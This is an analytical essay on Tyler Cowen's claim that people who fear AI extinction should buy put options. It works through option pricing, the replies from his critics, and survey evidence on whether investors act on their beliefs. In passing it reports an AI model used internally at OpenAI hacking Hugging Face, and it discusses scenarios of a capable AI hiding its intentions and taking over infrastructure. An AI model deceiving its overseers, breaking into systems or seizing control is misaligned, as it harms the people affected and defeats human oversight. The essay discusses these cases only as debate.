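# Tyler Cowen's argument that people who fear AI catastrophe should bet against the market

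## What has Tyler Cowen argued about AI catastrophe and financial markets?

Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University and a columnist. According to Fortune (2026), he has written on his blog, Marginal Revolution, nearly every day since 2003. Since 2023 he has argued against predictions that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity. Since 2024 he has also argued that people who make these predictions should own something that gains when markets fall, and that few of them do.

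Cowen is addressing people who think AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a catastrophe on that scale. He calls them "doomsters" or "worriers", others call them "doomers", and a more neutral name is "AI-risk believers". Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good, or to the circle of writers around the web forum LessWrong. Both groups use the term "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

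Cowen thinks AI is powerful. He and hundreds of other economists, researchers and industry figures signed a statement, discussed on a Cato Institute podcast, that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. When a friend asked what could stop or seriously slow its advance, Cowen answered "Not much" in an August 2026 column for The Free Press, an online newspaper. He disagrees with people who fear AI catastrophe about where such a powerful technology leads and how anyone could know.

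### Shorts, puts and hedges

A short position makes money when a share's price falls, while a "long" position, which means owning the share, makes money when the price rises. In the classic form of shorting, an investor borrows a share, sells it, and must later buy one to return to the lender. The investor profits if the price has dropped by then and loses money if it has risen. The potential loss is unlimited because a share's price has no ceiling.

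A put option also gains from a fall, but its buyer can lose no more than the premium, which is the price of the option. The option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date. Suppose an index fund trades at $100 a share, and a one-year put with a fixed price of $80 costs $1. Traders call this put "out of the money" because $80 is below today's price. It is cheap because it pays only after a large fall. If the fund drops to $50, the owner can buy a share for $50 and sell it for $80, gaining $30 before subtracting the $1 premium. If the fund stays above $80 all year, the put expires worthless and the owner loses the $1. The owner can also sell the put before it expires, and its value rises as the market falls.

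Suppose someone holds 1,000 shares of the fund, worth $100,000, and buys 1,000 of these puts as a hedge, meaning that they would offset some of the loss if the shares crashed. In a crash to $50, the shares lose $50,000 and the puts pay $30,000. In an ordinary year, the hedge costs $1,000 and returns nothing. Real premiums vary a good deal with the state of the market, but Cowen's practical advice to people who fear AI catastrophe is roughly to buy a hedge like this every year.

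### The 2023 essay and its critics

In a talk on effective altruism at the University of St Andrews in December 2022, before he turned to financial markets, Cowen praised the movement for its talent and its reform of charity, but said he was more sceptical than most of its members about the "extreme emphasis" on existential risk. He thought nuclear war, and war in general, was a larger danger than artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities in all areas. He did reason about the very long run when discussing war, arguing that a chance that is tiny in any one year becomes a good chance over a thousand years.

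Three months later, Cowen (2023) took a different line on AI in "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history", a March 2023 blog post that The Free Press reprinted that spring. He began by observing that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives under two unusual conditions. Their country dominated much of the world and kept them physically safe, and no truly radical technological change took place. He wrote that AI ends the second condition and that hardly anyone is psychologically ready for that.

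Cowen then argued that people can forecast the short-term effects of a major new technology, though imperfectly, but that no one is good at forecasting even the medium term. When the printing press was introduced, nobody had any real idea what it would bring, and the same was true of fossil fuels. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible. It also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and Cowen listed Europe's wars of religion among its possible harms, but he would still take it "in a heartbeat".

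Cowen concluded that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He therefore declined to argue with believers in catastrophe on their own terms. He thought intelligent people come to share their fears because destroying is easier than creating, which makes it easy to tell a story in which everything ends and very hard to tell a coherent one about a transformed world. So he expected anyone who imagines the future from a blank slate to grow more pessimistic the longer they do it. He was especially dismissive of long chains of reasoning, such as a nine-part argument resting on eight concepts that first came up on LessWrong eleven years earlier.

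Cowen concluded that AI development should go ahead. He thought the old stability was ending anyway, so the remaining question was whether people would benefit from the upheaval. He expected immense benefits from cheaper intelligence, including help against other existential risks. He preferred an American lead to a Chinese one and saw no prospect of an international agreement to slow down. He still supported work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and had funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

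Cowen doesn't mention share prices, traders or bets in the essay. His argument depends entirely on how little anyone can foresee, and his critics attacked that reasoning. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger widely read among people who fear AI catastrophe, called the mistake he saw in it the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which means moving from "we have no idea how this will go" to "so it will be fine". Uncertainty should make a confident optimist more worried and a confident pessimist less worried.

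Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI news, answered the essay passage by passage. He accepted Cowen's agnosticism about most technologies and about the near-term effects of AI, but not about systems more capable than people, which he regarded as different in kind from tools. He also objected that Cowen counted extinction as one distant scenario among many and so gave it a small share of the probability. Mowshowitz thought that once a nonhuman intelligence controls events, most possible futures are bad by human values, even without many of the detailed assumptions in any particular story of doom.

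This disagreement is more fundamental than the charge of fallacy. Agnosticism about outcomes does make extinction unlikely if extinction is a single peculiar outcome, but it makes extinction much more probable if many different outcomes lead to it. The history of the printing press doesn't settle which description is right, because the press had no aims of its own.

Cowen had anticipated one version of this complaint. He imagined a reader asking whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing, and replied that everyone is taking off anyway. That is a reason not to try to stop AI, but it doesn't address Alexander and Mowshowitz's question of how likely a catastrophe is.

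In May 2023, in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen introduced his appearance on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's interview programme, with the show's own summary of his position. According to the summary, Cowen argues that people who think AI will destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too ready to give up freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. The summary does not specify what would make their case convincing.

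### October 2024: the turn to finance

Seventeen months later, Cowen proposed a test in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), a short Marginal Revolution post devoted entirely to the market argument. He wrote it after an informal debate with believers at a conference in Berkeley. The post opens with what believers say "if you ask them whether they are short the market", so he had evidently been asking people this in person before he wrote about it, and the argument may be somewhat older than the post.

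People who fear AI catastrophe often told Cowen that nobody can short the apocalypse. He replied that an investor can profit from signs of deterioration well before the end, by shorting some markets or by "going long volatility", holding positions that gain when prices swing widely. He said the profits could relieve suffering in Somalia for the few years that remained. His argument depends on prices falling before the catastrophe, early enough for holders of put options to collect the money and use it.

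Many believers at the conference had insisted that no such warning would come, because a sufficiently capable AI would hide its intentions until it was too late. Cowen argued that if prices will not fall even partly in advance, then neither new events nor further thought about the believers' arguments will persuade even a few investors at the margin before the end. In his view, believers are in effect forecasting that their ideas will stop spreading. He also asked why they are so confident today if twenty more years of evidence would not persuade anyone else.

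Later that month, Cowen (2024) broadened his criticism in *Effective Altruists and finance theory*. He wrote that effective altruists will master the details of bed nets, animal welfare or asteroid risk until they can out-argue the specialists, but that he had never met one who understood finance at a comparable level. He listed ten replies to his question, from "Why should I have to gamble?" to "But I don't know when the world is going to end!", and dismissed them all as first-order errors. He was more interested in two replies he had never heard. One was an offer to study finance and look for a workable short. The other was that AI would soon be good enough to explain how to do it, and he found its absence odd because these people expect AI to be good enough to kill them. The one exception he named was the writer Aella, who he believed was in essence short the market.

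In the same post, Cowen also argues that current prices are a sort of referendum on predictions of doom and lend them no support. In an addendum responding to commenters, he suggests that people who fear doom keep buying puts with a small percentage of their wealth. They don't need leverage, meaning trading with borrowed money, though Cowen thinks a real pessimist should use it. He adds that the strategy doesn't depend on a strong version of the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that asset prices already reflect the available information. It only requires that the end of the world be bad for prices at some point, once people recognise that doom might be coming.

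Cowen's 2024 argument is in some tension with his 2023 essay, where he wrote that no one, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, can predict the longer-term results of a radical technology. If that is right, fund managers cannot predict them either, and prices that show no sign of doom reflect their ignorance along with everyone else's. The two positions are consistent only if markets do not need long foresight and merely react as trouble becomes visible. Cowen relies on this in the October posts when he tells believers to buy puts. It is less clear that he can rely on it when he treats today's prices as the market's judgment of the risk.

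### August 2026: shares of GDP and the price of insurance

The exchange resumed in 2026 over cybersecurity, a more ordinary danger. In April, Cowen warned in the Harvard Gazette's *Got personal financial, medical data you’d like to keep private?* (2026) that new AI agents would raise the odds of breaches in formerly secure computer systems within the next year. By August he thought the public was more alarmed than the likely cost justified. In Marginal Revolution's *How much will cybersecurity costs rise?* he called one partial estimate realistic but rather modest compared with the anxiety he was seeing. He then cited another estimate of $100 billion a year in added costs worldwide, an increase of about twenty percent. He wanted people who fear AI to state their worries as exact numbers and as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), so that everybody could "calm down just a wee bit". Half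 joking, he proposed that every expression of despair about AI safety carry a footnote with an estimated percentage of GDP.

World output is somewhat above $100 trillion a year, so the cyber estimate is slightly less than 0.1 percent of it. Any such figure is rough. *Who Pays?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes the costs of cyberattacks as difficult to estimate, even though the ransoms in individual cases are known. The fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid $4.4 million in 2021, and the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid $19 million in 2026.

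The request is fair, but the answer may not be reassuring. Someone who sees a one percent chance each year of losing everything can express that on Cowen's scale as an expected loss of one percent of that year's GDP. That is more than ten times the cyber figure, even without counting the loss of all later years. Cowen and that person would then be disagreeing again about the one percent estimate.

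Some readers objected that Cowen was making an "isolated demand for rigor", Alexander's phrase for holding an opponent to a standard of proof that one does not apply elsewhere. Cowen answered that he should not have to demand anything, because people who are really frightened ought to be eager to supply the numbers, whether or not anyone else does. He also complained in passing that very smart people's minds "turn to mush" on the subject of short selling.

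Tom Chivers, a British science journalist, replied that his median expectation was an enormous AI boom, which would make shorting a terrible idea, with some chance that AI kills everyone, which would make it pointless. Cowen (2026), in *Mistakes in financial economics*, told him to buy seriously out-of-the-money puts and stay long with the rest of his portfolio. He thought most bad scenarios pass through stages of great worry and partial catastrophe in which the owner of a put can cash in well before everyone dies. He argued that spending five or ten thousand a year on puts would be enough, and that a believer who turned out to be wrong could write the money off as a mistaken insurance policy.

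Cowen was asking for less than "short the market" suggests. He cited the speculator Victor Niederhoffer's view that an investor should never be net short (holding more bets on a fall than on a rise), and said his own view was not so different. The investor he described owns plenty of shares and a small amount of disaster insurance. He still drew a large conclusion from its absence, suggesting that believers sense, deep down, that things won't be so bad.

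In a third post that month, *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies*, Cowen (2026) responded to someone who had told him on Twitter that AIs will already control all the infrastructure by the time any humans begin to worry about a takeover. Cowen pointed out that this person was a human who was already worried. He asked again, as he had in 2024, why the believer should recognize a danger that markets will never price in, though he now conceded that the sudden-takeover view, while absurd to him, was not strictly self-contradictory. He also answered objections that Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had gathered from the blog's comments. Cowen wrote that not knowing which stocks to short is no great difficulty if the danger threatens the whole economy, and that a believer unsure of the timing does not need a ten-year option. He finished by speculating that the larger fear serves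 as "social glue" for the group that shares it.

In his Free Press column of that month, Cowen discussed Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invests in AI and had just lost $35 billion in two weeks of July. He did not find the loss especially worrying. He conceded that AI might be in a bubble and that one or more of the big companies might go bankrupt, but noted that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash. A put option on AI shares would pay out if such a bubble burst, whether or not its owner was right about extinction.

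People were still answering the challenge on 10 September, when Yglesias (2026) discussed it in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, a mailbag post in his politics newsletter, Slow Boring. He reported that the investment advice he had heard from people worried about AI safety was mostly to buy.

### Three inferences

Cowen's posts mix together three inferences that need different evidence. The first is that a person who expects an AI catastrophe would gain by holding puts. This depends on how likely the market is to fall before the catastrophe, how much the puts cost until it does, and what the owner could still do with the money. The second is that believers must privately doubt their forecasts, since they do not hold the puts. This could be wrong even if the puts are an excellent purchase, because people often pass up excellent purchases. The third is that market prices would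 reflect a catastrophe if one were likely. Cowen separated this claim from the others in 2024, when he wrote that the evidence from prices is embarrassing for believers whether or not they should be short. Still, the first inference matters to the other two, because if believers have nothing to gain from the bet, their failure to make it is little evidence of what they think, and there is no obvious way for their knowledge to affect prices.

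## Would someone who expects AI catastrophe gain by betting against the market?

Cowen recommends buying $5,000 or $10,000 of far out-of-the-money puts a year alongside an ordinary portfolio of shares. Whether this makes money on average depends on how often and how much the puts pay, and on what the owner can still do with the payment.

### An illustrative example

In an invented example, a believer spends $5,000 a year on one-year puts that pay 20 times the premium, or $100,000, in a crash and nothing otherwise. Ordinary causes such as recessions and banking panics bring on such a crash in 4 percent of years. The average payout is 0.04 × $100,000 = $4,000 a year, so the buyer loses $1,000 a year on average. Such a loss is normal for insurance, because sellers charge more than they expect to pay out. Buyers accept this because a dollar is worth more to them after a crash than before it.

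A believer also expects a yearly chance *q* of an AI-caused crash that the sellers of puts have not allowed for. Each dollar spent on puts then returns an average of 20 × (0.04 + *q*) dollars. On average, the believer breaks even if *q* is 1 percent and gains 20 percent, or $1,000 a year, if *q* is 2 percent.

*q* is the chance that AI causes a market fall early enough for the owner to collect and use the money. It is higher than the chance of catastrophe if AI accidents and scares often sink the market without leading to anything worse, and lower if many catastrophes come without warning. Leaving scares aside, someone who puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 2 percent and thinks a quarter of catastrophes would sink the market in advance has a *q* of 0.5 percent and loses 10 percent on average. If no catastrophe would sink the market in advance, the puts are ordinary crash insurance and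 the average loss is again 20 percent.

The answer also depends on how likely the believer thinks catastrophe is. Yglesias mentions 5 percent and 85 percent as chances of extinction that different believers might give. Spread over ten years at a constant rate, a 5 percent chance is about 0.5 percent a year, and the puts would lose money on average even if every catastrophe came with a warning. An 85 percent chance is about 17 percent a year, and the puts would gain about 15 percent on average even if only one catastrophe in ten came with a warning. On these numbers, Cowen's argument is much stronger against people who put the chance at 85 percent than against people who put it at 5 percent.

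Even a good bet of this kind usually loses. With a *q* of 2 percent, the total chance of a crash is 6 percent a year, so the chance of a decade without one is slightly better than even. In that case, the believer would have spent $50,000 and received nothing, despite having judged the risk correctly.

### The ten replies

Most of the replies that Cowen listed in October 2024 challenge one of the quantities in this calculation. He left most of the answers "as an exercise to the reader", but answered several of the replies in the same post or elsewhere.

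| What is in dispute | Replies on the list | Cowen's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trading at all | Why should I have to gamble? I don't know how to short, and amateurs shouldn't. | For someone with these views it is hedging. AI can explain how to do it. |
| Timing | I don't know when the end will come. Did the stock market foresee Hitler and the Second World War? | Keep buying puts. If markets price such risks badly, that is a further reason to buy. |
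| Collecting | How can I cash in if the end is sudden and the AI has reason to deceive us? | Prices will fall once people recognise that doom might be coming. |
| The use of money | What good is money if the world is ending? And if it doesn't end, life will be wonderful. | Spend the profits on relieving suffering before the end. He gives no answer to the second reply. |
| Better trades | My friends and I already made money on Nvidia. I can earn more by holding Nvidia. I'm not buying shares anyway. | Owning shares is an easy bet, because it pays normal returns even to people who are wrong about AI. He gives no answer to the third reply. |

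The replies about gambling and know-how are weak objections to buying a put, because the buyer can lose only the premium. The person who isn't buying shares avoids a loss in a crash but doesn't gain from one, so they have made a much smaller bet than Cowen is asking for. The other replies need more attention.

### Not knowing when

Cowen told Rob Wiblin that a believer doesn't need a ten-year option to deal with timing, and could instead buy a new one-year put each year. But the believer has to pay for the puts every year while waiting. Suppose someone sees a 10 percent chance of disaster between four and twenty years from now. At $5,000 a year, this person spends $20,000 before the dangerous period begins. After that, the yearly chance is about 0.7 percent, and in the example above the puts still lose about 7 percent on average if every disaster gives warning.

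Waiting for clearer signs of danger would save premiums, but other people can see the signs too, and puts cost more when many investors are nervous. If the price of the puts in the example doubled, they would pay only 10 times the premium in a crash. The total chance of a crash would have to reach 10 percent a year for the buyer to break even, so the believer would need a *q* of 6 percent instead of 1. In the autumn of 2026 many investors were nervous for ordinary financial reasons. As AI shares fell and borrowing costs rose, they turned to puts and to credit-default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower fails to repay, according to the Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff*. Kotlikoff (2026), in *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?*, reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, had dropped 8 percent from its 6 October peak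 by 1 November, which was not yet a crash. A put with a fixed price 20 percent below that peak would still have been out of the money, although its owner could probably have resold it for more than before.

The obvious alternatives are no cheaper. Few exchange-traded puts last more than a few years, and the longer ones cost more upfront. Someone who would rather bet on turbulence can buy a fund linked to the VIX, an index of how much option prices imply American shares will move over the next month. Nobody can buy the index itself, so the funds hold futures, contracts on its later value. In calm markets, later-dated futures usually cost more than those about to expire, and a fund that keeps replacing old contracts with new ones loses a little each time. One such fund, VIXM, lost about 90 percent of its value in roughly five years, and the Covid crash of 2020 only brought it back to its 2017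 level. Such a fund would suit someone who expects trouble within months, but it is a poor choice for someone who expects to wait ten years.

### What if shares boom first?

Tom Chivers objects that shorting loses money in a boom and is pointless if everyone dies. He is right about ordinary short positions, but his objection is weaker against Cowen's version, which uses put options. In a boom, the believer loses only the premium, and the rest of the portfolio rises with the market. Still, the puts don't pay off in either outcome Chivers mentions. They pay off if AI does great damage while people are still alive and trading, so he has reason to buy them only if he finds that outcome likely enough.

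A boom before the crash can also make the hedge fail. Suppose an index fund starts the year at $100, and a believer buys a one-year put with a fixed price of $80. AI enthusiasm lifts the fund to $160, and then a frightening accident cuts it by 40 percent, to $96. The put expires worthless because the fund is still above $80. Buying puts more often, at fixed prices that follow the market up, would solve this problem at a higher cost. Buying puts also means giving up the gains that the premiums could have earned in the boom. If shares triple, $5,000 of premium paid at the start would have grown to $15,000 in an index fund, so a believer who expects a boom should want the puts to do better than break even.

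Yglesias knows prominent people in AI safety who recommend the opposite trade, large purchases of out-of-the-money calls on index funds. A call is the right to buy at a fixed price, so these gain if the market rises a great deal. He says believers expect AI capabilities to accelerate in a transformative way and think this could lead to human extinction, but the first belief matters far more to an investor. In market terms, he sees the opposite of their view as the belief that AI is all a bubble. His argument is a good reason to own shares, but it isn't a reason to go without a hedge, and AI shares carry risks of their own, as the hedge fund Situational Awareness found in July 2026.

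A more formal argument for owning shares comes from "The end times portfolio is long", a November 2024 post on the blog Model Thinking, partly reprinted in *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025). The model has three assets: a safe bond, an AI share and a non-AI share. Each share's average return and variability stay the same from year to year. The investor dislikes risk and gives less weight to later years. A believer in doom differs only in giving those years even less weight.

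The main result is that the chance of doom has no effect on the best mix of assets. The usual solution for an investor choosing between one risky share and a bond shows why. The investor should put a fraction (μ − *r*)/(ησ²) of their wealth into the share, where μ is its average return, *r* the return on the bond, σ the standard deviation of the share's return and η the investor's aversion to risk. If the share returns 5 percentage points more than the bond, σ is 20 percent and η is 2, the investor should put 62.5 percent of their wealth into the share. The formula doesn't include the weight given to later years, so expecting to die soon doesn't change the mix.

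With two shares, the result depends on whether they tend to move together or in opposite directions. If the AI share tends to rise when the other falls, and both return more than the bond on average, the investor should always own some of the non-AI share, because each offsets part of the other's risk. If they tend to rise and fall together, a short position in one of them could make sense. The next part of the article is therefore about which of these patterns a believer could plausibly expect.

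The model is a good answer to the claim that believers should sell their shares. But it assumes that returns follow the same pattern until the catastrophe, which rules out the earlier market fall that Cowen's trade depends on. It also leaves out put options. Cowen would be happy for the believer to hold the model's portfolio and buy some puts as well.

Unlike Yglesias's acquaintances, some pessimists sell. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, a LessWrong post, describes how its author and the author's spouse sold their OpenAI equity in 2025. They had some doubts about the company, but the post attributes the decision mostly to "survival-weighting", which means judging an investment by what it will be worth in the futures where its owner is alive to spend the money. The couple thought that if they were still alive in 2040, OpenAI's shares would probably have become worthless one way or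 another. Someone who thinks survivors will mostly live in a world of successful, well-controlled AI would reach the opposite conclusion by the same method, and neither conclusion requires expecting a crash before a catastrophe.

### What would the money be for?

In the example, a dollar paid out in an AI crash counted the same as a dollar of premium. If the payout dollar is worth half as much, because there is little time left or little to buy, *q* has to be 2 percent instead of 1 percent for the believer to break even, and if it is worth a quarter as much, 4 percent.

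Cowen's suggestion of helping people in Somalia is good if there really are a few years left. Donors who want to prevent the catastrophe would probably rather have the money now, because research or campaigning paid for during a crisis may come too late.

The owner of a put also has to get paid. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* argues that for some risks, nobody who took the other side of the bet would still be solvent afterwards. Its main example is a default by the United States government, which would more or less destroy the financial system. Its author also considered betting against Tether, a digital currency tied to the dollar, but concluded that anyone willing to take the other side would probably collapse in the same event. A put on a share index is safer because a clearing house guarantees the contract, but a clearing house needs working banks and computer networks. Puts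 are therefore best suited to disasters that sink the market but leave the financial system running.

Cowen points out that if the world ends suddenly, a believer who bought the puts out of savings dies without having consumed less. This is true if the money would otherwise have stayed in savings until the end, but the believer could have spent it on a long holiday or given it away. In the Model Thinking article, investors who care less about the future should consume more now, though the effect is weaker for very risk-averse investors.

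Survivors bear most of the cost, since they would have had a use for the savings. The last reply on Cowen's list supports his argument here, because if life without a catastrophe will be wonderful, a survivor will hardly miss $50,000.

### Would markets fall in advance?

None of this settles the size of *q*. Cowen objects that a *q* close to zero amounts to predicting that the evidence will persuade no more investors, and he asks why believers are then so sure themselves. He added on Marginal Revolution in 2024 that most intelligent North Americans interested in the subject had already heard the arguments and were not convinced.

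Believers who expect a deceptive AI to hide the danger base their confidence on reasoning about what a very capable system with the wrong goals would do. They can do that reasoning today, so they can consistently be sure now and expect little new evidence. Similarly, an engineer can calculate that a bridge will fail under a load it has never carried, and years of light traffic add nothing to the calculation. But other engineers can check the calculation, and if most of those who checked it disagreed, the first engineer ought to be less sure. Cowen's question is therefore a fair challenge to a believer's confidence, but it doesn't show that a warning would come.

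His argument also assumes that investors who become persuaded will sell, and they might not. If a fund manager who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within three years bets on this and is wrong, the fund loses money and the manager may lose the job. If the manager is right, the bet pays only if enough other investors are persuaded while there is still time to enjoy the profit, which may never happen. Early in 2020, some people who took Covid seriously before the markets did made large profits on puts, but within weeks everyone could see the pandemic, and nearly all of the traders survived it.

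Cowen can reply that stock prices could fall even if no investor believed in extinction. A wave of cyberattacks that shut down banks would hurt company profits, and investors would sell for that reason alone. This is his best argument that the market would fall before a catastrophe, but it applies only to catastrophes that do visible economic damage beforehand.

Investors who become persuaded of the danger might even buy shares in AI companies, because evidence that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous is often also evidence that it will be very profitable. Suppose a group of AI companies will be worth $100 billion if things go well and nothing after a catastrophe, and investors put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent. Ignoring interest and any extra return investors demand for risk, the shares are worth $95 billion. Investors then see a new model and conclude that the good outcome is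 worth $200 billion and the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. The shares are now worth $170 billion, nearly 80 percent more than before, even though investors think catastrophe is three times as likely.

This also complicates Cowen's reply to Wiblin that a danger to the whole economy makes it easy to choose what to short. AI companies could prosper while many other firms failed, and an index in which AI companies have a large share might not fall.

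In the summer of 2026, after an AI model that OpenAI was using internally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Mowshowitz's *AI #181* called the hack "our clearest fire alarm yet". Technology shares did fall that summer, but West Virginia University's *From the AI Frontier* (2026), a monthly newsletter, linked the Nasdaq sell-off to cheap Chinese "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, so investors had apparently sold because of competition. They may have judged, correctly, that the hack was no threat to company profits, so the episode is weak evidence about how they would react to something worse. It does count against the idea that there will be no public warning at all, and it suggests that a warning can be clear enough to alarm believers without causing the fall in share prices that would make a put pay off.

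## Does failing to make the bet show that believers doubt their forecasts?

Cowen thinks believers' failure to buy puts shows what they really expect. He is relying on revealed preference, the economists' method of inferring what people want or believe from their choices rather than their words. In August 2026, he wrote that shorts "reveal your true soul" and dismissed the shares people own as easy bets. A far out-of-the-money put loses its whole premium in most years, so people have little reason to keep buying such puts unless they fear a crash.

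Cowen also notes that believers, who usually learn new subjects quickly, haven't looked into this one. In 2024 he considered that a better clue to what was going on than any of their arguments. He added that o1 and Claude, two AI models of the time, could already explain what was wrong with most of the ten replies.

Cowen inferred that believers privately expect AI to bring significant costs but not disaster. He offered another explanation in his "social glue" remark, where he imagined a believer who dismisses the added cybersecurity costs as "too mundane" a worry and won't let anyone take away the more dramatic fear. He said he is not generally a fan of psychoanalysing people's views, but that very smart people were making so many obvious errors on this subject that "one has to wonder".

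The idea that believers hold their fear for social reasons doesn't fit very well with the idea that they secretly expect things to be fine. Someone who clings to a fear because friends share it may still believe it completely. People also hold true beliefs partly for social reasons, and optimism about technology can bind a group together too. The social explanation might account for believers' lack of interest in finance, but it doesn't show that they doubt their forecasts. Cowen infers that doubt from their failure to bet against the market.

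### What a refusal to bet reveals

Whether a bet is worth taking depends on how likely a person thinks each outcome is and on how much money would be worth to them in that outcome. Take a bet that wins *W* dollars if there is a catastrophe and loses *L* dollars if there isn't. Let *p* be the person's probability of catastrophe, and let *v* be the value to them of a dollar after a catastrophe, relative to a dollar without one. If the stakes are small, they should accept when

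*p* × *v* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

Suppose the bet wins $100 or loses $10.

- Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent, but thinks a dollar would then be worth a twentieth as much, compares 0.5 × 0.05 × $100 = $2.50 with 0.5 × $10 = $5 and declines.
- Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent, and values money equally in both outcomes, compares 0.01 × $100 = $1 with 0.99 × $10 = $9.90 and declines.

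An observer who sees both people refuse can't tell that one thinks catastrophe is fifty times as likely as the other does. Offering them more bets would help only up to a point. The person at 50 percent would accept and refuse the same small bets as someone who puts the chance at just under 5 percent and values money equally in both outcomes, because *p* × *v* / (1 − *p*) is 0.05 for both. A person whose *v* is zero will refuse the bet at any probability.

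Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Leonard Savage's classic 1954 theory of how to infer people's probabilities from their choices assumes that a prize is worth the same to a person whatever else happens. In 1971 the economist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage about a man whose beloved wife needs a dangerous operation. The man might rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, even if he thinks the two are equally likely, because he would have little use for the money without her. Someone who inferred his beliefs from his bets would think him more hopeful than he is. Cowen risks making the same mistake when he infers from people's failure to bet on catastrophe that they doubt their forecasts.

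His point about intermediate disasters avoids much of this difficulty. If a panic over AI sinks the market while banks and shops are still open, a dollar may be worth more than usual, as it is in an ordinary crash. But the put is then a bet on the panic, so refusing it is evidence only about how likely the person thinks such a panic is. In the previous section's example, a believer would expect to break even on the puts if they saw a 1 percent yearly chance of an AI-caused market fall early enough to be useful. Someone might see a 10 percent yearly chance of catastrophe but expect only one catastrophe in twenty to sink the market beforehand. Their estimate of the chance of a useful market fall is then 0.5 percent a year, so they are right to refuse the puts despite being extremely pessimistic.

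Cowen finds it absurd to expect so little warning before a catastrophe. Even if he is right, people can sincerely hold absurd beliefs, and he wrote on Marginal Revolution that many of the people he debated in Berkeley professed this one. If they meant it, we would expect them not to buy puts. Not betting is much stronger evidence of doubt in someone who predicts years of cyberattacks and visible accidents first, because that person expects both a warning and a chance to use the money.

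### Do people invest as they say they believe?

Even a believer who expects plenty of warning may not act on that expectation. The best evidence on how closely investors follow their own forecasts comes from a survey of clients of Vanguard, one of the world's largest asset managers. The working paper *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2019, revised 2020) matches 46,419 survey responses with anonymised records of what the same people owned and traded. It covers surveys run every two months from February 2017 to June 2020. About 80 percent of the people Vanguard invited had ordinary retail accounts, and the rest had retirement plans through an employer. Respondents were about 60 on average and held an average of $520,000 at Vanguard.

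The survey asked respondents what return they expected from American shares over the next year and the next ten years. It also asked them to assign probabilities to five ranges for the next year's return, the lowest being a loss of more than 30 percent. On average they gave a loss that large a 5.3 percent chance, somewhat above its historical frequency of 3.7 percent.

People who expected higher returns owned only slightly more shares. Each extra percentage point of expected return went with 0.7 percentage points more of the portfolio in shares. The link is weak partly because people's survey answers measure their beliefs imperfectly. To reduce this error, the researchers combined two measures of each forecast, the number people gave directly and the average implied by the five ranges, which raised the estimate to about 1.2 points. Utkus (2021), in a summary with the same title, compares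 two otherwise identical investors, one expecting a return of 5 percent and the other 10 percent. The shares of their portfolios in stocks differ by just over five percentage points.

The standard formula from the previous section, (μ − *r*)/(ησ²), predicts a much larger difference. Under it, each extra point of expected return adds 1/(ησ²) points to the share of wealth in stocks. If the standard deviation σ is 20 percent and risk aversion η is 4, that is 6.25 points, about five times the corrected estimate. For the two investors in the example, the formula predicts a gap of about 31 points.

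Giglio and colleagues found several reasons for the weak response. Capital gains taxes discourage people from selling, and many retirement savers stay in their employer plan's default fund. Changes in a person's beliefs did little to predict when they would trade, but helped predict the direction and size of their trades. When the market crashed in March 2020, people's expectations fell sharply, but they sold only modestly. Someone who became frightened of AI in 2023 could easily still own the same index fund today without privately doubting their forecast.

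Some of the study's findings support Cowen. The response was nearly twice as strong among people who were extremely confident in their forecasts as among those with little confidence. Among extremely confident people who also logged in often and traded a lot, it was about 3.6 points, though that estimate is imprecise. Fear of a large market fall was also more closely related to people's portfolios than general uncertainty about returns was. A believer who follows markets closely and is sure that a crash is coming would therefore probably act on that belief. Many AI-risk believers are confident about AI but may not pay attention to their brokerage accounts.

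The study is limited as evidence about AI-risk believers because it measured how much people held in shares, not whether they bought puts, and only 2.5 to 4 percent of clients answered when Vanguard first contacted them. But buying puts takes more initiative than holding fewer shares, since most people have to ask their broker for permission to trade options and then keep buying new puts as the old ones expire.

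The more likely sincere believers are to buy puts, the more a believer's failure to own them suggests insincerity. Suppose an observer is 80 percent sure that a particular believer is sincere, and thinks that 10 percent of sincere believers and 1 percent of insincere ones would own puts. Learning that this believer owns none lowers the observer's confidence to about 78 percent. If instead 90 percent of sincere believers would own puts, it falls to about 29 percent. The Vanguard study makes the first case look more realistic, though Cowen writes as if something like the second were true.

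Counting how many people who fear AI catastrophe own puts could provide stronger evidence, but only if someone also knew how often sincere believers buy them. Cowen offers no such count and relies on conversations, Twitter and blog comments. People who have quietly bought puts have less reason to reply to him there than people who haven't.

### What believers do with their money

There do not appear to be any surveys of what AI-risk believers own or how much they save for retirement, so the evidence comes from individual cases. Cowen believes the writer Aella is in essence short the market, and she is also pessimistic about AI, so her trade matches her stated belief. Most of the other known cases involve buying shares.

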